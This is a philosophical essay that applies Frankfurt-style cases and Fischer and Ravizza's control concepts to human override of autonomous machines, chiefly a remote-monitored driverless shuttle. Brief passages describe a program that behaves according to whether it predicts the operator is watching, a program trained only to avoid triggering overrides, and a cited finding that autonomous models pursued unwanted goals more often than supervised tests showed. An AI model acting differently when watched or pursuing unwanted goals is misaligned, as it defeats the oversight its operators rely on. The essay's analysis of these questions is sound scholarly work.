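# Frankfurt Cases, Regulative Control and Human Override of Autonomous Machines

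## Frankfurt's argument, two kinds of control, and human override

A Frankfurt case is a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Someone does something for her own reasons, while a person or device in the background stands ready to make her do it if she shows any sign of doing otherwise. She shows none, so the person or device never intervenes. The cases are named after the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used one in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) to argue that a person can be responsible for an act she could not have avoided. Philosophers call the background person or device a counterfactual intervener, because it would have intervened only if events had gone differently. They call the events that did lead to the act the actual sequence.

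Engineers build something much like this on purpose. Many self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial systems have a human supervisor who can stop, block or replace what the machine is doing. This power is called an override, and it usually goes unused. An override is unused on a given occasion if it is in place, or people believe it is, and nobody exercises it.

So in both settings something waits in the background and does nothing. It is less clear whether the resemblance goes deeper. Frankfurt's agent is a human being, and what waits in the background may be a human or a machine. With an override, the machine acts while a human waits, and others may want to blame that human if things go badly.

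### The principle at stake

Frankfurt argued against the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), the claim that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. To be morally responsible here is, roughly, to be a fitting target for praise, blame, gratitude or resentment.

The principle is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. People blame Kurt until they learn that a bully forced him to do it, or that a neurological disorder compelled him. Criminal law similarly requires that the accused had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the conduct. But PAP states only one of several conditions for responsibility. Kurt also has an excuse if he reasonably believed the lunch was his, and that excuse depends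 on what he knew, not on what he was able to do. The difference between ignorance and inability matters when an operator does not know the state of her equipment.

PAP became central to the free will dispute because, combined with determinism, it implies that nobody is responsible for anything. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the reasoning. If determinism is true, the actual past and laws allow only one future, so nobody can do anything other than what she in fact does. According to PAP, a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise.

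The middle step has an argument of its own, which Carl Ginet first developed in 1966 and which philosophers call the Consequence Argument. Nobody has power over the past or the laws of nature. Nobody has power over the fact that the two together entail everything that comes later. So nobody has power over what comes later. (A poker player holding two pairs has no power over his rival's drawing a straight flush, and none over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over losing the hand.)

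Incompatibilists hold that determinism and responsibility exclude each other, and many of them accept some version of this reasoning. Compatibilists reject it. For a long time most of them disputed the middle step and tried to show that a person in a deterministic world could still have done otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires. Frankfurt instead denied PAP.

### Jones and Black

Frankfurt began with threats. Suppose Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he then does it. Frankfurt thought Jones's responsibility depends on what moved him. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat would have shifted him, the threat took away none of his options, and the case has no bearing on PAP. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is hardly responsible. In the third case, which does bear on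 PAP, Jones is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision and not out of fear. Frankfurt judged him just as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though he would have done the same thing in any case.

A defender of PAP can reply that this Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black.

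Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather keep his involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black can see that Jones is going to decide on something else, he takes steps that make Jones decide on the act and carry it out. Frankfurt imagines that a twitch of the face might reveal the decision in advance, and critics have attacked this prior sign ever since. Frankfurt deliberately left open what steps Black would take. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's nerves, and readers can choose whichever satisfies their own theory of what "could not have done otherwise" means. As it turns out, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it without any intervention from Black.

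Jones could not have avoided the act, yet it seems wrong to excuse him for that reason. Frankfurt's argument depends mostly on his explanation of why. Without Black, Jones would have had the same reasons, reached the same decision and done the same thing, so what made the act unavoidable had no part in producing it. In ordinary excuses, like the bully in the cafeteria, the same circumstance removes the alternatives and makes the person act, so it is easy to suppose that the lack of alternatives is what excuses him. In Frankfurt's story, Black removes the alternatives but never intervenes, and the lack of alternatives no longer looks like an excuse.

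Frankfurt concluded that PAP is false and considered replacing it with the principle that a person is not responsible if she acted because she could not have done otherwise. He noted that determinism might still rule out responsibility under this principle, but he rejected the principle for a different reason. He thought that people who plead "I had to" also mean that they did not really want to do it. He proposed instead that a person is not responsible for what she has done if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise.

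In a footnote to the paper, Frankfurt wrote that anyone who thinks the example relies too heavily on a human manipulator may replace Black with a suitably programmed machine, or with natural forces that involve no will. Black's role is to stand by, which doesn't require a mind. Later philosophers took up the suggestion. John Martin Fischer (2012) retells one version in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, in which Black has put a chip in Jones's brain and a computer monitors how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones had leaned towards Romney, the computer would have made him choose Obama. Jones chooses Obama unprompted, so the computer only monitors him, and this override also goes unused.

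Philosophers have not settled any of this. Fischer has defended the argument since the early 1980s, but even he allows that a survey might find that most philosophers who think about these matters are unconvinced. He also reports that some journals had decided to stop publishing papers on the cases. According to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism, there is still no clear victor.

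### Guidance control and regulative control

If responsibility does not depend on having alternatives, it presumably depends on something else. Fischer and Mark Ravizza make an influential proposal about what that is, starting with the example of driving a car.

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, first describes an ordinary right turn. The driver means to go right and the car goes right; had she meant to go left, it would have gone left. The second case puts the driver in a driving-school car with two sets of controls. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls the learner Sally. She steers to the right, and the instructor, who is happy with that, leaves the second set of controls alone. But if Sally had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have stepped in and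 steered the car right, just as it actually went.

Sally does the steering, and the instructor contributes nothing to the turn. She therefore has guidance control, which an agent has when her act comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism, whether or not she could have acted otherwise. She lacks regulative control, which is guidance control plus the power to bring about a different act or outcome. The driver in the ordinary car has both, which is probably why people seldom notice the difference. Fischer marks it by saying that a driver in Sally's position controls the car but does not have control *over* it.

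The car case leaves the driver more options than Black leaves his subject. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, discusses a close variant, in which a hidden fault in the steering would send the car right whatever the driver tried, and he concedes that she could still have decided and tried to go left. He compares her to a man in a 1689 story by John Locke, who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays, not knowing about the lock. That man could have got up and tried the door. Black removes even those options, because he would intervene in the decision itself.

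In Fischer's definition of guidance control, a mechanism is the way an act comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or stimulation by a surgeon's electrode. A mechanism is reasons-responsive if an agent acting from it can recognise reasons and act differently in a suitable range of cases where the reasons differ. The test is to hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. For Jones, this means asking what his ordinary deliberation would have led to if he had had a good reason to refrain. The test leaves out Black, because his interference would be a different mechanism. Jones can therefore respond to reasons even though he is unable to do otherwise. Fischer requires only moderate responsiveness, meaning that the agent recognises reasons in a coherent pattern and acts on a reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case, so a weak-willed person can meet the requirement.

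The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Someone under secret electronic control might respond to reasons very well, but the responding would not be hers. On Fischer's account, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which means having certain beliefs about herself. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which uses guidance control to explain what "meaningful human control" of weapons and vehicles would require, describes these beliefs. She must believe that her decisions have effects in the world and that other people may react morally to those effects, and she must have proper evidence for both beliefs. In the paper's example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew that the method was random and relied on it anyway.

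Fischer handles a consequence, such as a collision, in two stages. First, the bodily movement that turns the wheel has to come from a reasons-responsive mechanism. Second, the outcome has to be sensitive to that movement, meaning that a different movement, followed by the same kind of process, would have led to a different outcome. The test leaves out any "triggering event" that did not occur, meaning a backup cause that would have produced the same outcome by another route. The instructor's grabbing the second wheel is such an event, and once it is left out, where the car goes depends on what Sally does.

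Fischer calls his position semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility whether or not it rules out the power to do otherwise.

### What a human override can do

Overrides differ first in when the human intervenes. The tightest arrangement requires a person to approve each act the machine proposes before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some writers on autonomous weapons insist on this and want an operator to take a "near-time decision" to start every attack. Under supervision with a stop button, the machine carries on unless the human halts it. Under remote takeover, the human, perhaps in another city, can operate the machine herself. Some systems allow no override after launch. One definition of autonomous weapons covers exactly these systems, robots that select and engage their own targets once somebody has launched them.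 People exercise any control they have over such a weapon before launch, when they design it and when they decide to use it.

Whether an override arrangement resembles a Frankfurt case depends largely on what happens when the human does nothing. If every act needs approval, doing nothing blocks the act. Any act that takes place therefore has a human decision in its actual sequence, and no silent bystander corresponds to Black. Arrangements with a stop button or a takeover do resemble a Frankfurt case, because the machine continues when the human does nothing, and the actual sequence may run from start to finish without the human intervening.

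They resemble it to different degrees, because a stop button can only end what the machine is doing, while a takeover can substitute another act. The remote driver may steer round an obstacle, speed up or back away. A pilot can also substitute another act by overruling a collision avoidance system, the onboard equipment that swerves an aircraft clear of another that comes too close.

Black can substitute the act he wants for whatever Jones is inclined to do, and Sally's instructor can likewise make the car go right. A stop button can play that part only where the act in question is stopping, since stopping is all it can guarantee. If a machine carries on and does harm, a working stop button would have prevented the harm, which is roughly the opposite of Black's role of ensuring the act. The two also intervene at different points. Black gets Jones to *decide*, while a typical stop button works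 on the brakes or the power supply and leaves the program's own output as it was, so in that respect it is more like the lock on Locke's door.

### A shuttle at a crossing

The example of a driverless shuttle makes these arrangements easier to compare. The shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route at about the speed of a bicycle. An operator in a control room some kilometres away watches its camera feeds and has a stop button that only applies the brakes. A pedestrian steps out as the shuttle nears a crossing, and the shuttle can still stop in time if something or someone applies the brakes.

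In the braking shuttle case, the version with the best outcome, the program detects the pedestrian and brakes. The operator has her finger over the button and would press it a moment later if the shuttle did not slow, but she does not need to.

In the version with the unpressed button, the program fails to brake. The operator sees the pedestrian but does not press the working button, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian.

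The version with the dead button is identical as far as the operator can tell. The shuttle fails to brake, she sees the pedestrian, she does not press the button, and the shuttle hits him. But a fault she does not know about has cut the link between the button and the brakes. If she had pressed it, the shuttle would still have hit him.

The operator of the braking shuttle seems to be in the same position as Black, or Sally's instructor, because the shuttle was going to stop either way and it stopped by itself. Whether the shuttle has guidance control of its stop depends on whether a braking program can respond to reasons at all, and on what it could mean for a program to own its mechanism, if ownership is a matter of having beliefs about oneself. It may also depend on how certain it was that the operator would have stopped the shuttle, since an operator, unlike Black, might look away and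 fail to intervene in time.

In the unpressed button case, the operator could have brought about a different outcome but did not press the button. Is she responsible for the collision, and does it matter why she held back? In the dead button case, she lacks that power without knowing it. If Frankfurt is right that lacking an alternative does not excuse a person when the lack played no part in what she did, the operator seems to have no more of an excuse than she would with a working button. But it is odd to blame her for failing to stop a shuttle she could not have stopped, so perhaps she is to blame only for not trying.

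The shuttle's program may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input and internal state, or it may choose its outputs partly at random, as language models usually do. If it is deterministic, then in those exact circumstances it could do only one thing at the crossing even before anyone installed a button, and it is hard to say what alternative the operator's presence takes away. If it chooses partly at random, it is unclear what the operator, or anyone else in Black's position, could check beforehand to learn that it was about to go wrong.

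## Thought experiments about a machine whose override never fires

Suppose the shuttle's program has guidance control of its braking. It responds to reasons and meets whatever conditions a program must meet to own its mechanism. Does the operator at the stop button take away any of that control?

Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result whether or not an operator is in the control room, because it keeps the program in control and varies only the reasons it faces. For a shuttle about to brake, a reason to do otherwise might be that the object ahead is a drifting plastic bag, or that a lorry is following too closely for a hard stop. The program passes if it would recognise such situations in a sensible pattern and would drive on in at least one of them.

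The philosopher Yishai Cohen has proposed a principle that would settle the matter more quickly: whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties, meaning what the agent is like in itself, regardless of its surroundings. An operator several kilometres away changes nothing inside the shuttle, so on this principle the operator's presence would not affect whether the shuttle's mechanism responds to reasons. But Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, note that Fischer and Ravizza never explicitly endorse this principle, and they find the case for it weak. Cohen points out that being a mile from a post office plainly doesn't matter, but it doesn't follow that no external property matters.

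### Five features of Black

Whether an unused override removes regulative control depends on how closely the override resembles Black. In *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, Fischer (2012) requires that Black's presence make it impossible for Jones to do otherwise and that it play no part in explaining what Jones does. In Frankfurt's story, Black meets the first condition because he would ensure the same act and is reliable. He meets the second because he stays idle, is unknown to Jones and is outside Jones's mechanism. Frankfurt and Fischer were writing about people, not stop buttons, so applying these five features to the shuttle is an inference from their work, and one could dispute it at several points.

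Black ensures that the agent performs a particular act. The operator behind the braking shuttle ensures only that it stops short of the pedestrian, since she would intervene only after seeing that the program had not slowed it. Cohen's *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* explains a useful distinction drawn by Kadri Vihvelin, a philosopher who defends PAP. A *Bodyguard* steps in once the agent begins to do the unwanted thing, while a *Preemptor* steps in earlier, on an involuntary sign that the agent is going to do it. Vihvelin holds that no story about a Bodyguard can refute PAP, presumably because an agent who has begun to do otherwise has already done otherwise in a small way. The operator is a Bodyguard at best, and whether anyone could be a Preemptor towards a program depends on whether its output has a reliable prior sign. She therefore resembles Black only in guaranteeing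 an outcome. This difference may matter little to the pedestrian, who cares that the shuttle stops in time and not which component applied the brakes.

Black never fails to intervene when needed, whereas a human operator may freeze or be looking at another screen. In *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, de la Torre Dwyer argues that the problem is more basic than human error, because the classic story calls Black an agent but treats him as if he had no agency. De la Torre Dwyer models the story with finite state machines, which are diagrams of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and argues that restoring the intervener's agency also restores alternative possibilities to the actual sequence. If that is right, a human override is a poor way to remove alternatives, because the operator might not press it and the shuttle could then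 run on. Frankfurt could answer that a machine may take Black's place, but a human override needs a human. The shuttle still has guidance control, since an unreliable operator only leaves more outcomes open.

An override that never fires can still contribute to some of a machine's acts and not others. Black watches and does nothing, and so does the operator with a stop button. But suppose the shuttle runs only while the control room sends it a steady all-clear signal. The signal then helps cause all of the shuttle's movement, and an operator who seems to be doing nothing is continually letting it go on. She is still not part of the explanation for why it brakes.

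Jones does not know about Black, so Black cannot be among his reasons for acting. Real overrides often come without this guarantee, because engineers design the machine and its override together, and the machine may contain information about the override.

It is also hard to say where the agent's mechanism ends. Black's chip is inside Jones's skull, yet Fischer counts its interference as a different mechanism. A watchdog program on the shuttle's own computer, which would apply the brakes if the main program failed to, raises the same problem. One engineer might call it part of the braking system and another an independent safeguard, and its physical location wouldn't settle the question. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, quote the philosopher Neil Levy making a similar objection about people, that philosophers mark off mechanisms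 by the very intuitions those mechanisms are supposed to support. A human with one button in a distant control room is an easier case, because almost any way of drawing the boundary puts her outside the mechanism.

### A stop that would have happened anyway, and a collision that would not

When the shuttle brakes by itself and an alert operator would otherwise have stopped it, she resembles Black with respect to the outcome, provided that the program takes no account of her. If we suppose that the shuttle can have guidance control at all, it has guidance control of the stop but lacks regulative control over whether it stops. The learner in the dual-control car is in the same position.

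The likeness breaks down when the program fails to brake, the operator leaves a working button unpressed, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. Pressing the button could have prevented the collision, and the button took no option away from the program. If the program had braked, the shuttle would have stopped without any interference. (The button has no bearing on whether a program can ever do other than what it does.) Because another outcome was possible, the operator can't be used, as Frankfurt uses his intervener, to show that the harm was unavoidable, and the case is not a counterexample to PAP.

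In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) describes a variation in which Black tosses a fair coin just before Jones votes. On heads, Black lets Jones vote for Obama, as Jones is about to do. On tails, he would make Jones vote for Romney instead. The coin lands heads and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Fischer calls Black an "untriggered pre-empter" here, because he would have replaced the act, and an "untriggered ensurer" in the ordinary story. An unpressed stop button is a pre-empter, because pressing it would have prevented the collision. Fischer thinks neither kind of idle intervener affects whether Jones is responsible. No source draws the conclusion for machines, but by the same reasoning the shuttle's failure to brake comes from its own mechanism, however ready the operator was to intervene. The unused override therefore doesn't affect guidance control, even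 though it differs from Black in the ordinary story.

An override that lets the operator take over the controls could play Black's role in a collision. Suppose the operator has mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow. The program fails to brake, so she never touches the controls, but if it had braked, she would have overruled it and driven on. The shuttle would therefore have hit the pedestrian whatever the program did. The case requires only a takeover control and a bad camera image, not malice or brain surgery.

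### Emergency braking behind a human driver

A close everyday parallel reverses the roles, with the machine ready to override the human. A driver sees a child run into the road, brakes, and stops in time. Her car has automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. It would have braked a moment later if she had not.

Nobody has to assume for the sake of argument that this driver has guidance control. The backup system is a device with no agency to give back, so de la Torre Dwyer's objection does not arise. It would have stopped the car if she had not, but it did nothing, and it is part of the car rather than part of how she decides. It falls short of Black in one respect, because it acts on the brakes and leaves her free to decide not to brake. It may also sometimes fail. Still, she stopped the car, and it would be strange to give her less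 credit because the car would have stopped anyway.

If the driver keeps guidance control while a machine stands ready to override her, it is hard to see why the shuttle would lose it because a human operator stands ready to do the same. Someone who thinks the shuttle lacks guidance control must therefore point to something about the shuttle itself rather than the operator's readiness to intervene. This too is an inference from the symmetry of the two cases.

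*Designing a Guardian Angel*, by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, describes a car that takes control from someone driving manually when it detects an accident it can avoid, with no time for a warning. The researchers note that safety functions such as anti-lock brakes are always active, while drivers can switch comfort functions such as adaptive cruise control on and off. They add that Airbus aircraft and some trains already have automation that can act against the human operator. They told 24 drivers about the system, then put them in a simulator. On one route, a police car sped across as the driver pulled away from a stop line, and the driver's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters had drivers take a photograph and write a message on their phones, so that they all missed the sign for the last turning. The car braked hard and made the turn for them.

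The override fired in both scenarios, so the experiment provides no evidence about overrides that never fire. But a small change would make the second route a Frankfurt case. If the driver had seen the sign and turned left herself, she would have gone exactly where the car would otherwise have taken her.

These drivers knew about the system, though, as most owners of cars with emergency braking presumably do. That knowledge makes no difference if a driver brakes because of the child, but it does if she brakes late because she is counting on the car, since the unused override then helps to explain when she braked. Maurer and colleagues also warn that drivers who hand more tasks to automation may become less able to drive safely, as airline pilots have already become less able to fly safely. If so, an unused override may, over some years, alter the mechanism it is supposed to be separate from.

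### A machine that knows about its override

In the thin sense needed here, a machine "knows" about its override if it carries information about the override that can affect what it does. Does this knowledge change which options the machine has, or only why it acts?

In a case from Cohen, Julie stands at the edge of a cliff, and an injured camper on the opposite cliff needs help. The gap is far too wide to jump. Black, hundreds of miles away, has put a device in her brain that detects an involuntary sign whenever she is about to decide to step off towards the other side. If the device detected the sign, Black would press a button and a bridge would appear. Julie knows all this, but helping would make her late for a once-in-a-lifetime concert, so she walks away.

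Cohen assumes for the sake of argument that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true. On that assumption, Julie could have helped the camper, but only because Black was ready to act. Cohen then imagines that the bridge is already there and that Black would remove it if the sign appeared. In that version, Black takes away her ability to help even though he never acts. Cohen doubts that her knowledge makes the difference, because Black would press the button if the sign appeared, regardless of what anyone knew. He allows, however, that Julie might be unable to cross at all if she lacked this knowledge, and that someone who learns that a lift button will set off a fatal explosion may lose the ability to press it as a result.

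Knowing about an override usually doesn't change the agent's options, but it may mean that Fischer's requirement that the intervener play no part in explaining the action is not met. In Fischer's final wording, a fact has no bearing on whether someone is responsible if it does not help to explain why he acted as he did. Once the shuttle's program takes the operator into account, her presence may well help to explain why the shuttle braked.

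The case then looks less like Black and more like the threats with which Frankfurt began. One program brakes for the pedestrian and would have braked with the control room empty. It resembles the Jones who acts on his earlier decision and not out of fear, and the operator remains irrelevant. Another program brakes because it predicts that the operator will otherwise stop it, and a gentle stop scores better than an emergency one. For that program the unpressed button is part of the actual sequence. This need not destroy guidance control. A motorist who slows down on seeing a police car is responding to a reason, even if it isn't the one we would hope for. But Frankfurt's explanation of why Black doesn't matter is no longer available, since subtracting the operator would change what happens. To tell the two programs apart, an engineer would keep the program and the pedestrian fixed and vary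 only the program's evidence that someone is watching. (Whether a machine that knows about its off switch has reason to leave the switch working is a separate problem, for which researchers have built a formal model called the off-switch game.)

Training complicates this further, because past overrides can help build the mechanism that now operates without intervention. Suppose the developers record every time an operator pressed the button and train the program to avoid repeating the behavior that prompted it. Today's operator does nothing, so the program would act the same way without her. But without the whole history of overrides, it might never have learned to brake at this crossing.

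That by itself seems no reason to deny guidance control. A learner may steer well today because her instructor grabbed the wheel in earlier lessons, and we still say that she is steering. Guidance control depends on the mechanism that training produced. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the concept to trained AI systems. The paper contrasts a mechanism sensitive to moral reasons with one sensitive to the scores of a reward model, a program that rates outputs during training as a stand-in for human approval. The two behave identically in situations that training covered but differently in others. Spizzirri illustrates the difference by comparing a calculator with a lookup table that returns 2 for "1+1".

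Spizzirri does not discuss overrides, but the contrast applies to them too. The shuttle may have learned to protect pedestrians, or it may have learned to avoid whatever used to make operators press the button. Nobody could tell which from its behaviour at an ordinary crossing. The difference would appear if a parked van hid a pedestrian from the cameras and only the shuttle's radar detected him, because operators would never have pressed the button for a pedestrian they could not see. Spizzirri cites a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues that leading models given tools and autonomy pursued unwanted goals far more often than supervised tests had suggested. This finding fits the reward-sensitive reading but does not establish it, and Spizzirri concedes that there is not yet a test that distinguishes genuine responsiveness from a good imitation in a given system.

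### Levy's idle neurosurgeon

The argument so far has assumed that an idle override can change which outcomes are open but leaves the agent's capacity to respond to reasons unchanged. Levy does not think anyone is entitled to assume this.

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy introduces the *Frankfurt enabler*, a counterfactual intervener who would make an agent able to do something if the right signal came. His best-known example, which Cova retells in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, is a woman called Jillian who sees a child drowning while she walks along a beach. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water, so strong that panic would stop her if she attempted a rescue. She underestimates the phobia and thinks she could manage it. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to go in, he would dampen the fear and she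 would save the child.

Jillian walks on and the child drowns. She seems responsible for the death, because she could have prevented it. Without the neurosurgeon, she would deserve blame for not trying but not for the death. Yet the neurosurgeon never intervenes. Levy concludes that merely counterfactual conditions can help determine an agent's capacities. He sees no principled reason to count idle interveners who would enable an agent but ignore those who, like Black, would obstruct one. He suspects that the urge to ignore them comes from a mistaken picture of the mind as confined within the skull. Levy shows only that defenders of Frankfurt cannot assume Jones has kept the capacities responsibility requires, not that Jones has lost them.

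A shuttle can have an enabler too. Suppose its brakes are too weak to stop it on a wet hill, but the operator would add an emergency brake as soon as she saw the program begin to slow. The program never brakes, so she does nothing, but it could have stopped the shuttle only because she was there. An unused override may therefore even give a machine control over an outcome, which is the reverse of what Black does.

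Fischer does not mention Levy, but he discusses cases with the same structure, and his answer applies to Jillian. He defends the principle that if a fact is irrelevant to the causal explanation of a person's action, it is irrelevant to her moral responsibility. He calls this the Irrelevance Principle. In one apparent counterexample, John sees a child struggling in the water and can't be bothered to help. In one version he could easily have saved the child, while in another, sharks he didn't know about would have eaten him on the way. The sharks do not explain why he stayed on the beach, yet they seem to relieve him of responsibility for failing to save the child.

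Fischer replies by distinguishing how responsible someone is, what she is responsible for, and whether she is responsible for anything at all in the situation. He applies the principle only to the third issue. The sharks affect what John is responsible for, but he is to blame for something with or without them. Likewise, the neurosurgeon affects whether Jillian is responsible for a death or only for not trying. On this view, the operator's readiness to intervene can change what a machine is responsible for without changing whether it had the kind of control that responsibility requires.

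The restriction saves the principle but also weakens it. Frankfurt wanted to show that Jones is responsible for the very act he could not avoid, but a defender of PAP could agree that Jones is responsible for something. Fischer needs a further reason to think that Jones's vote differs from John's failure to save the child.

Cova offers one, along with a way of arguing against PAP that does not depend on it. He separates two arguments that people tend to conflate. The indirect argument starts from the premises that an ordinary Jones is responsible and that adding an idle Black makes no difference to responsibility. It follows that the Jones of Frankfurt's story is responsible too. In the direct argument, we judge Frankfurt's Jones responsible without comparing him to an ordinary Jones, and since he could not have done otherwise, we conclude that PAP is false. Levy objects to the premise that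 an idle intervener makes no difference, and the direct argument does not use that premise.

Everything then depends on the immediate judgement, so Cova tested whether people make it. He gave 200 people a story about a security guard who decides on his own to steal a car, but who has a device in his brain that would have made him decide to steal it if he had not. Of the 179 who said that the guard could not have avoided the theft, 163 held him responsible. Hardly any of them explained their answer by imagining the story without the device. Most said that he had made a choice or acted on his own. The result supports Cova's description of how people judge, but it cannot show that they judge correctly, and the story was about a man, not a machine.

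Levy replied that intuitions have sources. Cova and Naar report that he thinks the direct judgement may rest on the same assumption that the mind is confined to the skull. Cova and Naar respond by changing the examples. They think the apparent conflict arises because Levy compares Jillian, who fails to do something, with a voter, who does something. Suppose that Jillian has no phobia, but an idle intervener would have prevented her from deciding to save the child. People do seem to excuse her for the death, just as they blame her for it when the intervener would have helped. Idle interveners matter to omissions in both cases because whether someone has failed to do something depends partly on whether she could have done it. A vote, by contrast, is the same act whether or not an intervener was waiting. Cova has a similar example, in which a neuroscientist would have made Jillian terrified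 of the water if she had tried to save the child.

This is the help Fischer needed, and it applies to the operator who mistook the pedestrian for a shadow. The shuttle's braking is an action, and an unused override does not change it. Its failure to prevent a collision is an omission. If the operator would have overruled any braking, then the program, assuming it has guidance control, is responsible for not braking but not for the collision. An ordinary stop button would not excuse the program in this way, because it would not have prevented the shuttle from braking.

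Levy also worries that an idle intervener might remove the capacity to respond to reasons. Cova and Naar reply by separating general from specific capacities. A trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general capacity to serve, but not the specific capacity to serve then and there. Idle interveners easily alter specific capacities, such as Jillian's capacity to save this child. The capacity to respond to reasons is general, and Jillian has it even without the neurosurgeon. Her fear of deep water would not excuse her if she walked on and stole an old lady's purse.

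This answer seems good enough for people, but it is harder to defend for machines. Cova and Naar allow two accounts of a general capacity. It may be a real property of the agent, as fragility is a property of a glass even when packing would keep it from breaking, or it may be a matter of what the agent would do in normal circumstances. Black's presence is abnormal, so Jones keeps his general capacities on either account. But if a shuttle's operator is on duty on every trip and would correct every mistake it made, she is part of its normal circumstances. On the second account, the shuttle's general capacity to respond to pedestrians might then include her. Excluding her requires holding that the capacity is a real property of the program. That view is reasonable, but Frankfurt's story about Jones does not require it.

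### If machines cannot have guidance control

All of this assumes that a machine can have guidance control, which Battaglia (2026) denies in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*. She argues that autonomous systems, weapons in particular, cannot properly meet either of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, and that calling them "autonomous" obscures the difference between a person who answers for her conduct and a device that runs without help.

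Her reason is that both conditions belong to relations between people. She understands responding to reasons as taking part in asking for and giving them. Owning a mechanism, for her, means understanding how one's actions come about and accepting responsibility for them before others who may demand an account. Machines, she says, turn inputs into outputs but do not recognise others as moral equals or answer blame with justification or remorse.

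The argument is strongest on ownership, which on Fischer's account requires beliefs about oneself and about how others may fairly react, and a braking program has no such beliefs. It is weaker on reasons-responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza's test requires a pattern of recognition and reaction across possible situations, and its wording does not require a conversation. Battaglia reads more into the condition than its definition contains, though she might reply that a sensor reading is not a *reason* for anything until someone can be asked to justify acting on it. Spizzirri, by contrast, leaves open whether some differently built system could respond to reasons in the full sense.

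If Battaglia is right, an unused override takes no guidance control from a machine because the machine never had any. Engineers still need to know whether the shuttle stopped because of its own program or because of its operator, and which outcomes were possible while the operator waited. The comparison with Black helps with these questions about causes and possibilities, even if nobody would praise or blame a shuttle. On Battaglia's view, questions of guidance control apply only to the people involved, including the driver whose car is ready to brake for her and the operator who saw the pedestrian and did not use the override.

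## Thought experiments about the operator who does not press stop

On most trips the shuttle drives itself while its operator watches the camera feeds and never presses the stop button. Does being ready to press it give her control of the shuttle, or is she only a spectator? Nine years after his paper on Jones and Black, Harry Frankfurt described a driver in much the same position. He thought that someone can guide what happens while doing nothing.

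### The driver who coasts downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt imagines a car rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt thinks the driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

The example belongs to a dispute about what makes a movement an action. On the dominant view, a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Frankfurt objected that this view defines action by what came before the movement. He thought the important thing was whether the agent guides the movement while it happens, which an agent can do simply by being ready to correct it.

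Frankfurt's "guidance" is closer to Fischer and Ravizza's regulative control than to their guidance control, despite the similar name. Sally, the learner in the dual-control car, has guidance control even though she could not have made the car go anywhere else. The coasting driver guides his car in Frankfurt's sense only because he could have changed its course. If his steering and brakes had failed without his noticing, he would hardly have been guiding it.

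The operator behind the braking shuttle is prepared and able to intervene, so on this view she may share in guiding the stop. In the unpressed button case she is able to intervene, but whether she was prepared to depends on why she held back. If she had fallen asleep, or had decided to let the shuttle hit the man, she was not prepared. In the dead button case she may have been fully prepared, but she could not intervene, so she did not guide the shuttle.

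The comparison isn't perfect, though. Only the driver could be guiding the coasting car, because gravity doesn't respond to pedestrians, but the shuttle has a program that constantly corrects its speed. The driver can also steer, whereas the operator can only press stop, so at most the operator guides whether the shuttle keeps going.

### Di Nucci's objection

Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that the coasting driver undermines Frankfurt's own case against the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). Suppose Black wants Jones to kill a man called Smith. Frankfurt's claim that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith requires that Jones kill him either way, for his own reasons or because Black makes him. But if Black worked Jones's brain and nerves directly, Jones could not correct or stop what his body was doing. By Frankfurt's 1978 standard, Jones would not be guiding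 his movements, so he would not be acting, and it would be Black who killed Smith, using Jones's body.

It doesn't follow that Jones would have *avoided* killing Smith, and Di Nucci gives two answers to this. The first is that Frankfurt has to prove that Jones would not have avoided it. The second is that Jones was about to decide against the killing, which is why Black had to step in. Jones does not kill anyone in the end, and it is hard to see what more we could ask of him.

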